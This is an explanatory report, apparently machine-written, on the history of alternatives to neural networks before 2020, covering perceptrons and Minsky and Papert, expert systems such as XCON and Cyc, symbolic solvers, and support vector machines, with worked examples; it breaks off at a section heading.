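# Attempts to replace neural networks and language models before 2020, and what their record shows

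## What neural networks and language models are, and what counts as replacing them

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer writes. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. Neither idea was the obvious choice for much of the field's history. From the 1950s to 2019, researchers also tried to build intelligent machines from logic and hand-written rules, from statistical methods with tidier mathematics, and from closer copies of the brain. They tried many ways of modelling language besides predicting the next word.

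None of these alternatives clearly beat neural networks as a general method. That record matters now because a number of researchers predict that a new design must replace today's language models. But the record is mixed. Neural networks were themselves losing to other methods for nearly half of those years, and the transformer, the design used in current language models, was introduced in 2017 and displaced an older kind of neural network.

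### What a neural network computes

A neural network is built from units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5 in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this total into an output of 0.70.

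A network arranges many such units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, they would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. If the network has to choose among categories, a final step called the softmax converts the last layer's numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

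The designer chooses the network's architecture, meaning its layers and connections, and training sets the weights. In their 2015 review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, three of its central figures, compare the weights to knobs and say that a typical system of the time could have hundreds of millions of them. For them, the main attraction is that the hidden layers learn their own features. In older pattern-recognition systems, an engineer had to decide what the program should measure in an image, such as edges or corners, before any learning began.

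### How gradient descent and backpropagation set the weights

Training starts with random weights and a measure of error, such as the gap between the network's output and the right answer on a set of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with another batch of examples, often many thousands of times. Researchers judge the trained network on a test set of examples not used in training.

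The hard part is getting the gradient. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network would take one run per weight, which is hopeless with millions of them. Backpropagation gets all the numbers in one backward sweep, using the chain rule of calculus. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a toy function, L = c(a + 2b), where a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2. The forward pass computes 2b = 2, then a + 2b = 5, then L = −10. The backward pass starts from L:

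- L is c times the sum in brackets, so a small rise in that sum changes L by −2 times as much.
- The sum rises one for one with a, so the derivative for a is also −2.
- It rises twice as fast with b, so the derivative for b is −4.
- The derivative for c is the sum itself, 5.

If the goal were to reduce L, a gradient step of size 0.01 would move a to 3.02, b to 1.04 and c to −2.05, and L would fall from −10 to about −10.46. Training a real network involves the same kind of calculations on a far larger formula.

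Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, points out that the backward sweep takes about as much computation as the forward one. He traces the efficient form of the method to work by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 that did not mention neural networks. The method became widely known in the field only through Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They stressed that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task.

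### Recurrent networks and the transformer

A plain layered network takes an input of fixed size, but texts vary in length. A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and feeds its hidden values from each step into the next, so earlier words can affect later outputs. The best-known version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, uses gates to control what it stores and forgets.

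The transformer drops the recurrent network's step-by-step loop. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe its central operation, self-attention, in *Deep Learning for AI*. Each position in the text has a query vector (a vector is a list of numbers), which the network multiplies with the key vectors of the other positions to get matching scores. It rescales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of another set of vectors, the values. A word can therefore draw directly on any other word in view, however far away. Backpropagation trains a transformer as it trains a recurrent network.

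### Language models and perplexity

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It usually does so one word at a time, because the probability of a sequence is the probability of the first word, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the joint probability the model gives the words, taken to the Nth root for a text of N words. The root corrects for length, since the joint probability shrinks with every extra word. For example, if a model gives four words the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/16, each based on the words before it, their joint probability is 1/1024, or 2^-10. The inverse is 2^10, and its fourth root is 2^2.5, about 5.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.7 equally likely words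 each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would reach the minimum of 1.

For decades the standard language model was the n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, trained three of them on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using one previous word lowered it to 170, and using two lowered it to 109.

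Counting works poorly for sequences that never occurred in the training text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a corpus contains "the cat gets fed" but never "gets fed" after "dog". An n-gram model cannot apply the pattern to dogs. A neural language model represents each word as a vector, and similar words have similar vectors, so what it learned about cats also raises the probability of "fed" after "the dog gets". Its training error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word, so lowering that error is the same as lowering perplexity on the training text.

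### Three sizes of change

"Replacing" a neural network can mean several things, and evidence about one of them may be worth little for another.

The smallest change is a modification inside an architecture. Early networks mostly used the sigmoid or similar curves, which flatten out for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls. Researchers replaced these curves with the rectified linear unit, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. According to Bengio and colleagues, this made deep networks trainable without the elaborate preparation they had needed before. The change mattered a good deal in practice, but it left the layers and the training method as they were.

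A new architecture is a bigger step. It changes which computations the network performs and how they connect, but backpropagation still trains the network. Examples are the move from the LSTM to the transformer and the introduction of the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across an image instead of giving each unit a separate weight for every pixel.

The largest change is to drop neural networks or next-word prediction altogether. This is a new paradigm, meaning a different combination of architecture, training objective, data and learning rule. This category includes expert systems, which use hand-written rules, and support vector machines, which compare examples through a fixed similarity function. A method can also drop one without the other. N-gram models predict the next word without a neural network, and a neural network can learn language from a different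 objective.

The transformer is itself a neural network, so its success is good evidence that new architectures sometimes replace older ones, but not that neural networks get replaced.

### What it would take to clearly beat neural networks

A new method clearly beats the existing one (the baseline) if it does better on tasks people care about when both get equal data, computation and tuning, and if it remains better as both are scaled up. Each condition excludes a kind of apparent success that has misled people before.

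The requirement about tasks exists because a better score on a convenient measure may not mean better performance on a task. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better speech recognition or translation, although the two usually improve together. They also warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical.

Equal conditions matter because a new method often comes with other improvements. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft reported in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. But the network had trained on extra images made by warping the digits elastically, while the support vector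 machine had only simpler distortions such as shifts and rotations. When trained with similarly simple distortions, the network also had an error rate of 0.6%, so most of its apparent lead came from the data. Tuning can also mislead, because designers choose a method's settings by trial, such as the size of the gradient step, and tend to try harder with their own invention than with the baseline.

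The ranking of methods can reverse as data and computing power grow. Support vector machines won ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, in 2010 and 2011, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, won by about ten percentage points. Its design was similar to that of a document-reading network Yann LeCun described in 1998, but it had 60 million weights instead of 60,000, and by 2012 there were more than a million labelled images to train it on and graphics chips fast enough to do so. A comparison limited to small datasets and 1990s hardware would not have shown this reversal.

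AlexNet's win did not fully meet this strict standard either, because nobody equalised the contestants' computing power or tuning effort. Computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks anyway, because the gap in performance was large and kept widening as networks grew.

In this report, an alternative "failed" if it did not become the better general method. A failed alternative can be useful. Jurafsky and Martin still recommend n-gram models for some smaller tasks, because these models are simpler, quicker to train and easier to interpret. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an OpenAI robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube using both neural networks and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts.

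### A timeline to 2019

Neural networks went out of favour twice, from about 1970 to the mid-1980s and again from the mid-1990s to about 2010.

| Period | Standing of neural networks | Events | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1969 | Rising | McCulloch and Pitts describe a simplified neuron (1943). The Dartmouth workshop gives AI its start as a field (1956). Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, an early learning network (1958). | Jurafsky and Martin; IEEE Spectrum |
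| About 1970 to mid-1980s | Out of favour | Minsky and Papert prove limits on what a single perceptron can compute (1969). Expert systems draw funding and acclaim in the early 1980s. | Jurafsky and Martin; IEEE Spectrum |
| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | In favour | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation (1986). Banks begin to process cheques with LeCun's networks. | Understanding AI |
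| Mid-1990s to about 2010 | Out of favour | Support vector machines and probabilistic models take over much of the research. A small group revives deep networks (about 2006), and they set a speech-recognition record (2009). | Simard and colleagues; LeCun and colleagues |
| About 2010 to 2019 | Dominant | AlexNet wins ImageNet (2012). The transformer appears (2017) and goes on to dominate language processing. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun receive the Turing Award (2019). | IEEE Spectrum; Bengio and colleagues |

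Sources differ on when neural networks fell out of favour for the second time. IEEE Spectrum describes them as already unfashionable by the 1990s, but Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that they had been extremely popular in the early 1990s and out of favour only for the past five years. They also reported that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be.

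One technical reason for the doubt, LeCun and colleagues recall, was a common belief that gradient descent would get stuck at poor settings of the weights, where no small change could reduce the error. This turned out to be rare in large networks, but few people in the 1990s could train one large enough to find out.

Most of these witnesses were neural-network researchers recalling their own grievances. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), writing as historians of science in *Neurons spike back*, also describe a symbolic camp that long mocked and ostracised the people who worked on networks. Research on networks continued nonetheless. At one point LeCun's system read more than a tenth of all the cheques deposited in the United States, and both the LSTM and the neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and co-workers published in 2003 date from the second slump.

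## Symbolic AI: rules and logic in place of learned weights

Symbolic AI researchers wrote knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and their programs reasoned over these by logic or search. The approach gained most when neural networks first went out of favour, around 1970, and for roughly fifteen years it was what most people in the field meant by artificial intelligence. Historians and participants still disagree about how it became dominant, and much of the dispute concerns a 1969 book about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network.

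### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The simplest perceptron is a single unit with a hard threshold instead of the smooth sigmoid. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to the bias. If the output was 1 and should have been 0, it subtracts the same amounts.

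Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which means outputting 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Both weights and the bias start at 0.

- For inputs 1 and 0 the total is 0, so the output is wrongly 0. The first weight and the bias rise to 1.
- For inputs 0 and 0 the total is now 1, so the output is wrongly 1. The bias falls back to 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the total is 0, which is wrong again. The second weight and the bias rise to 1.
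- A second look at 0 and 0 brings the bias back to 0.

With both weights at 1 and the bias at 0, the unit now gets all four cases right. Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that the rule always succeeds after a finite number of corrections if a correct setting of the weights exists.

For "exclusive-or" no such setting exists. This function gives 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. The four cases then require:

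- inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so b ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no amount of training can find weights that meet all four conditions.

Adding a hidden layer lets the network compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit computes "or" (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5) and another computes "and" (weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5). The output unit subtracts the second from the first, with a bias of −0.5. The difficulty in the 1960s was training such a network. Rosenblatt's rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right answer, and the training examples contain right answers only for the output unit.

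### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied a somewhat larger machine in their book *Perceptrons*. It has a layer of fixed detectors, each of which examines some of the points in an image, and one trainable unit that takes a weighted vote of the detectors. They asked which visual tasks such a machine can do and how much machinery each task takes. They proved that at least one detector must examine all the points if the machine is to tell whether the number of black points is odd. This task is called parity, and exclusive-or is the version with two points.

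Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that a small perceptron can tell triangles from squares, but that a very large one is needed to tell whether a figure is a single connected object. By his count, more than half of *Perceptrons*, his book with Marvin Minsky, was about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

None of these theorems covered networks with trainable hidden layers, which can compute parity. Minsky and Papert's view that extending the perceptron to several layers would be "sterile" was an intuitive judgement, not a proof that such networks could not be trained.

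Papert still held a version of that judgement in 1988, after backpropagation had become popular. He pointed to a published experiment in which a small network with a hidden layer learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training repetitions, each showing one of the four input pairs. Learning to answer yes to just one of the two pairs that require it is much easier than learning both in the same network. Papert and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, the added difficulty of combining tasks like this can grow without limit. He suspected that the newer networks would have the same problem, and he complained that all the demonstrations were toy-sized and that no theory showed the networks would work at larger sizes. This was a fair description of the evidence in 1988, but it failed as a forecast because neural networks later improved greatly with size.

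### How the book came to count as a refutation

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned the account, repeated in many textbooks, that *Perceptrons* showed neural networks could not work and researchers sensibly moved on. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official reading of the debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, came out of the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority structure and way of allocating resources. Specialists in the area had read the same results in quite different ways. Researchers rewrote the official history when neural networks revived.

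Money was one factor. Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research said his office gave Rosenblatt much less than ARPA (later DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency, gave symbolic AI. Olazaran quotes him, according to KubeDojo's web history *The Perceptron's Fall*.

Papert, who was on the other side of the dispute, confirmed some of this. He told the story as a parody of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill one sister so that the other could keep the riches of "Lord DARPA". He admitted to "some hostility" and said he had believed that neural networks were diverting funds and effort into misleading applications. But he denied that the book was meant to kill off neural network research. He said that researchers wanted one mechanism to explain all intelligence and funders rewarded sweeping claims, so people treated a study of particular tasks as a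 verdict on neural networks as a whole.

Papert had an obvious interest in this defence. Olazaran's thesis has a different weakness. It starts from the principle that a theory's technical superiority results from a controversy closing, so it rules out, before any historical work, that the controversy closed because one theory was technically better. The inequalities above hold regardless of who paid for the research, and nobody in 1969 had a practical, widely known method for training hidden layers.

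Computing power is a less convincing explanation for the early decline. Papert remarked that the celebrated networks of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, the field needed a training method more than it needed better machines. The efficient form of backpropagation also dates from 1970, but it came from outside neural-network research. The evidence best fits a mixed account in which a real technical obstacle made neural networks vulnerable and a well-funded rival helped turn that obstacle into a reason for giving up on them.

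### How a rule-based system reasons

A rule-based system uses a list of current facts and a list of if-then rules instead of trained weights. A program called an inference engine looks for rules whose "if" part matches the facts, applies one of them, and adds its conclusion to the facts. It then looks again, because the new fact may allow another rule to apply.

As a toy example, suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive but no disk controller, and the cabinet has one free slot. The system has three rules:

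1. If the order has a disk drive and no controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and the cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller is in a slot and no cable joins it to the drive, add a cable.

At first only rule 1 matches. Once it has added the controller, rule 2 matches, and then rule 3. After that no rule matches, and the system stops with a complete order. Engineers call this forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the order needs a cable. The system finds the rule that concludes "add a cable" and turns that rule's conditions into new questions. It repeats this until it reaches facts it already has or a condition fails.

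The list of rules a symbolic system applied is a full explanation of its answer. An engineer who finds a mistake can correct the responsible rule without retraining anything. Neural networks of the time provided no such explanation and had to be retrained to correct a mistake.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980. Digital's customers could combine parts in many ways, and orders often went out with pieces missing. XCON checked each order, added what was missing and planned where the parts would go in their cabinets. It saved the company an estimated $40 million a year.

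The task suited the method because it was narrow, skilled staff could state most of the rules, and a wrong configuration soon became apparent. But the rules had to keep changing because Digital kept releasing new products. Over seven years the system grew to about 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to modify.

Each rule can create or remove a fact that another rule depends on. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but the person adding a rule has to work out which ones do. Exceptions make this worse. If a new product breaks an old rule, someone has to narrow the old rule's conditions, or add a more specific rule and make sure it takes precedence.

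Some builders of expert systems decided which rule took precedence by giving each rule a number for its certainty. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, called this a trap because builders ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly outweigh another, and the scheme became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Expert systems also had trouble with questions their builders had not foreseen. An expert system has nothing to fall back on outside its subject, and it usually cannot detect that a question falls outside it. Douglas Lenat's stock example was a medical program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles because someone had entered reddish spots. Adding more medical rules would not prevent this mistake, because the program would still lack the fact that cars are not patients, along with countless other facts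 too obvious for any expert to mention.

### Cyc: the plan

Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, set out to write those obvious things down. He had already built two programs, AM and EURISKO, that searched for interesting mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb. Both made promising discoveries, then stopped making them unless he added more rules by hand. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that the United States had created MCC to counter a large Japanese AI programme.

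In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that a program with a broad enough store of knowledge could handle unfamiliar problems as people do, by falling back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with something remote. A doctor, for example, may think of an infection as an invading army. Such a program would also be easier to extend, because each new item would resemble one already there. The person entering it could copy the old item and edit the differences.

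The first article the team encoded was a three-sentence encyclopedia entry on coke, the fuel. They made a record, called a frame, with named slots for coke's properties, such as being a gray solid fuel, consisting mostly of carbon, and being a residue of a process called coking. They also made frames for coking and smelting. Then they moved whatever information they could to more general frames. Nearly everything they had written about irrigation, for example, turned out to be true of transporting things in general.

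The knowledge that the encyclopedia's author had taken for granted came next. This included the facts that each half of a split piece of coke is still coke, and that industry would not turn coal into coke unless the coke was worth more. Understanding even two short sentences could require a lot of this knowledge. To connect "Napoleon died on St. Helena" with "Wellington was saddened", a program needs to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. That depends on facts about how news of famous people travels and who would want to bring a general news of his old enemy.

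Lenat and colleagues estimated that encyclopedia articles came in about 400 types. They planned to encode one article of each type themselves, then have a larger, lightly trained staff encode the rest. A one-volume encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, mostly a paragraph long, so at one paragraph per person per day the work would take about 150 person-years. In 1985 a typical article needed dozens of new common-sense frames, and they guessed that this would level off at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles. They said they would have to rethink the whole project if, for instance, they could not represent every type of article after a few years.

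### What the team entered, and what Lenat expected

By 1995 the plan's emphasis had moved from the text of the encyclopedia to what its readers already knew. Lenat's examples included that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He reported that the work had taken about a century of human labour and had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written assertions.

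The team had also replaced the simple frames with a richer logical language, because a slot and a value cannot easily express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or a statement about what one country believes another wants.

The system also handled exceptions in a new way, treating each assertion as true by default and only within a stated context. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but the heart is visible during heart surgery, and neither is visible in total darkness. When assertions conflicted, the program compared the arguments for and against a conclusion instead of multiplying certainty numbers. This was more careful than what most expert systems did, but someone still had to write down the exceptions and contexts.

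Lenat did so much by hand because he believed a machine could not learn from text until it had a large store of common sense. For example, "pen" has different meanings in "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", and a reader needs to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell which is which. Lenat argued that word statistics could not settle such cases. In *When Will Machines Learn?* he called the lack of a store like Cyc the main bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition. He thought a million or so assertions would "prime the pump", and the system would then begin to learn by reading. He had originally expected this to begin in the mid-1990s, and in 1995 he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

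### The outcome

It did not happen in those ten years or in the twenty that followed. In *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 per rule. Liu finds no evidence that the system ever reached general intelligence.

According to Liu's archival research, Lenat expected in 2001, when Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, that members of the public would add 10 million within a year over the internet. He expected the total to reach 100 million by 2007, about what he thought a typical person knows, but it had reached only about 30 million by 2022. Reading remained the obstacle because turning ordinary English into logic was far harder than turning logic into stiff English, which Cyc could do by about 2000. In 2023 people were still checking each new assertion by hand.

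The 1985 estimate of 150 person-years is less clearly wrong than it looks. It covered only the one-volume encyclopedia, and Wolfram remembers people at MCC expecting a few thousand person-years in all. By that figure, the project took about as much labour as its founders had planned. Its failure was that the work did not produce a system that could learn by itself.

Cyc found paying users. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the head of Lucid, a company formed to sell the technology, describes work with the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return suitable patients for a study and explain how it chose each one. Lenat later said that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions used in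 its answers were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was of some use to the project. Liu counters that the known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems and database integration, which other companies sold without any universal store of common sense.

Outsiders could rarely check either claim. Cyc never appeared on public benchmarks, and its owner, Cycorp, kept most of the system closed. Wolfram asked for access several times over the years and never got it. Lenat eventually told him, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus." Wolfram had proposed a test, which the two men never ran, of Cyc on arithmetic stories, such as how many marbles Mary has left after some fall down a drain. His own software could solve the equations but lacked the common-sense knowledge to set them up.

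Because of the secrecy around Cyc, the case against it rests partly on missing evidence. But outsiders could test Lenat's claim that statistics would never settle the meaning of sentences like the ones about the pen. By the end of 2019, neural language models were correctly choosing what a pronoun referred to in about 90% of a standard set of similar puzzles, without a hand-written store of common sense. This result is stronger evidence against the theory behind Cyc than anything known about the system itself.

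### The defence of Cyc

Lenat defended his approach by arguing that AI needs both statistics and logic. In *Why AI is only Half the Answer* (2018), he complained that everyone else was working on statistics. Shortly before his death, he made the case in more detail with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of purely neural AI. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 requirements for trustworthy AI. A system like Cyc can show every step of a long argument and the source of each piece of knowledge, whereas a language model's output may be merely plausible. They wanted to combine the two. This was a considerable retreat from the original plan to build a foundation of logic first and add learning later.

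In his obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus called Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He pointed out that the company was still in business after decades, which very few AI firms can match, and that the problem Lenat chose still had to be solved. He thought Cyc's biggest problem, from an academic point of view, was that it was proprietary. Marcus also quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who considered it the most expressive large knowledge base in existence. Forbus's testimony is stronger evidence here than the company's age, because survival shows that customers found something useful, which is compatible with Liu's description of an expert-systems firm.

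Wolfram, a friendly rival who built his own products on formal computation, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment". But language models had picked up a great deal of common sense from patterns in text, which strongly suggested to him that common sense does not depend on structured logic. He acknowledged that a direct symbolic method might be far more efficient, and perhaps more reliable.

Wolfram also thought that language models could not do tasks for which people need serious formal computation. The models have since become strong at mathematics, so that part of his argument now looks weak. Exact calculation by a separate program is still useful, and language models now often use such programs.

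A few researchers have continued in Lenat's direction with more open tools. *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) uses goal-directed commonsense reasoning to address the same list of requirements. It also describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that Cyc's closed design may be one reason.

### Where explicit search and logic still win

Symbolic methods have lasted best where people can state a problem exactly and a nearly right answer is not good enough. Timetabling, checking chip designs and verifying software are typical cases. A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and searches for an arrangement that meets all of them.

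Suppose Ann or Bob must work tonight. If Ann works, so must Carl, and if Bob works, so must Carl, but Ann and Carl cannot work together. A solver first tries having Ann work. This forces Carl to work, which breaks the last condition, so the solver records that Ann cannot work. Bob must therefore work, and so must Carl, which satisfies every condition. Modern solvers do this with millions of conditions. They record the cause of each failure so that they can skip large numbers of other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

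SAT solvers can prove that a problem has no solution, which a neural network's guess cannot do. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle an old puzzle about whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. The solver's proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

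Proof checkers such as Lean and Coq apply the same strictness to ordinary mathematics. A mathematician writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by the permitted rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used Coq to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map. The original 1976 proof had used a computer to check more cases than people could reasonably verify.

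A proof checker works the same way whatever the source of the proof, so it works well with a neural network. If the network suggests a hundred steps and ninety-nine are wrong, the checker will reject those ninety-nine. The checker cannot detect mistakes in translating the original problem into formal language, so people still have to check the statement of the theorem.

Search also strengthens learned judgement. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to look ahead. In 2017, DeepMind measured how much the search contributed in a successor, AlphaGo Zero. The full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, while the same network without look-ahead was rated 3,055. With a gap that large, the weaker side would almost never win a game.

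## Support vector machines and probabilistic models

The methods that displaced neural networks in the mid-1990s also learned from data. Support vector machines classify new examples by comparing them with stored training examples. Graphical models describe how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Researchers could prove much more about both methods than about neural networks, and for some years both often performed as well as neural networks or better.

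### The widest margin

A support vector machine, like a perceptron, separates two classes with a weighted sum and a threshold. If one setting of the weights works, many others usually do too, and Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first one it finds. The support vector machine instead uses the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The empty strip around this boundary is called the margin.

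Suppose each example is a single number, one class contains 1 and 2, and the other contains 4 and 6. Any threshold between 2 and 4 separates the classes, and a threshold of 3 gives the widest margin. Only 2 and 4 affect this choice, so changing 6 to 60 would make no difference. These two examples, which lie at the edge of the margin, are the support vectors.

In general, the machine computes w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and b is the bias, and outputs the sign of the result. Each training example has a label y of +1 or −1. Training finds the smallest weights for which y(w·x + b) is at least 1 for every example. The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. In the example above, w = 1 and b = −3 give −1 for the input 2 and +1 for the input 4, and the margin is 2 wide.

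Real classes often overlap, and then no boundary meets all these conditions. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) lets examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty set by a constant called C. A high C makes the machine fit the training examples closely, while a low C gives a wider margin but more mistakes on those examples.

### The kernel trick

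A straight boundary cannot solve exclusive-or from the two inputs alone, but it can if their product is added as a feature. If each input is coded as −1 or +1, the product is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match, so a threshold on the product gives the right answer. This approach can be generalised by adding every product of inputs up to some degree. But Cortes and Vapnik point out that with 200 inputs and products of four or five of them, this can mean a billion features.

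Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published a way around this in 1992. The best weights are always a weighted sum of training examples, so the machine needs only the dot product of pairs of examples, which is found by multiplying their matching features and adding the results. A kernel is a function that computes this dot product directly from the original inputs, without computing the features. For example, if u and v each contain two inputs, K(u, v) = (1 + u·v)² gives the same number as computing six features for each, including a multiple of the product of its two inputs, and taking the dot product of the two lists.

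The trained machine computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

and answers with the sign. Each training example xᵢ votes for its own class yᵢ. Its vote counts in proportion to its similarity to the new example, K(xᵢ, x), and to a weight αᵢ that training has set. This weight is zero for every example that is not a support vector.

For exclusive-or, the kernel above gives each of the four input pairs a similarity of 9 to itself and 1 to each of the others. All four are support vectors with α = 1/8, and b is 0. The inputs 1 and −1 should give +1. This pair's similarity to itself contributes 9, the other positive pair adds 1, and the two negative pairs subtract 1 each. The total is 8, and multiplying it by α gives the correct output, +1.

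A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between examples grows. It corresponds to an infinite number of features, but evaluating it takes only one short formula.

### Why researchers preferred it

Finding the α values is a convex problem, so any competent program reaches the global optimum instead of getting stuck at a worse solution. Two people with the same data, kernel and C therefore get the same classifier, whereas a neural network's result could depend on its random starting weights, its step size and how long it was trained. Convexity guarantees the best α values only for a given kernel and C, which users still had to choose by trial.

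A machine with billions of features could memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. Cortes and Vapnik address this risk by citing a theorem for classes that separate perfectly. In that case, the expected error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, however many features there are.

"Support-Vector Networks" (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) reports results for support vector machines trained on 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Raising the degree of the polynomial kernel from 2 to 7 increased the number of features from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁶. The error rate fell only from 4.7% to 4.3%, and the average number of support vectors per classifier rose only from 127 to 190. An early convolutional network designed for digits had an error rate of 5.1%.

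LeCun worked in the same group at Bell Labs. Interviewed by Tom Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the field's history, he called support vector machines "a really cool idea" but said the field had made a methodological mistake by dropping well-performing networks for lack of a satisfying theory. LeCun (2007) had made the same complaint at the time in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, where he diagnosed the NIPS conference with "acute convexivitis" and argued that when theory and experiment disagree, the theory is wrong.

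This is fair to convolutional networks but less so to ordinary ones. In LeCun's 1998 comparison of digit classifiers, a plain network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had an error rate of 4.5%, against 1.4% for a standard support vector machine. A researcher without a specialised design or years of practice in training networks was better off with the support vector machine. LeCun used a slide in his 2007 talk to rebut the saying "Only Yann can do it".

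### Where support vector machines break down
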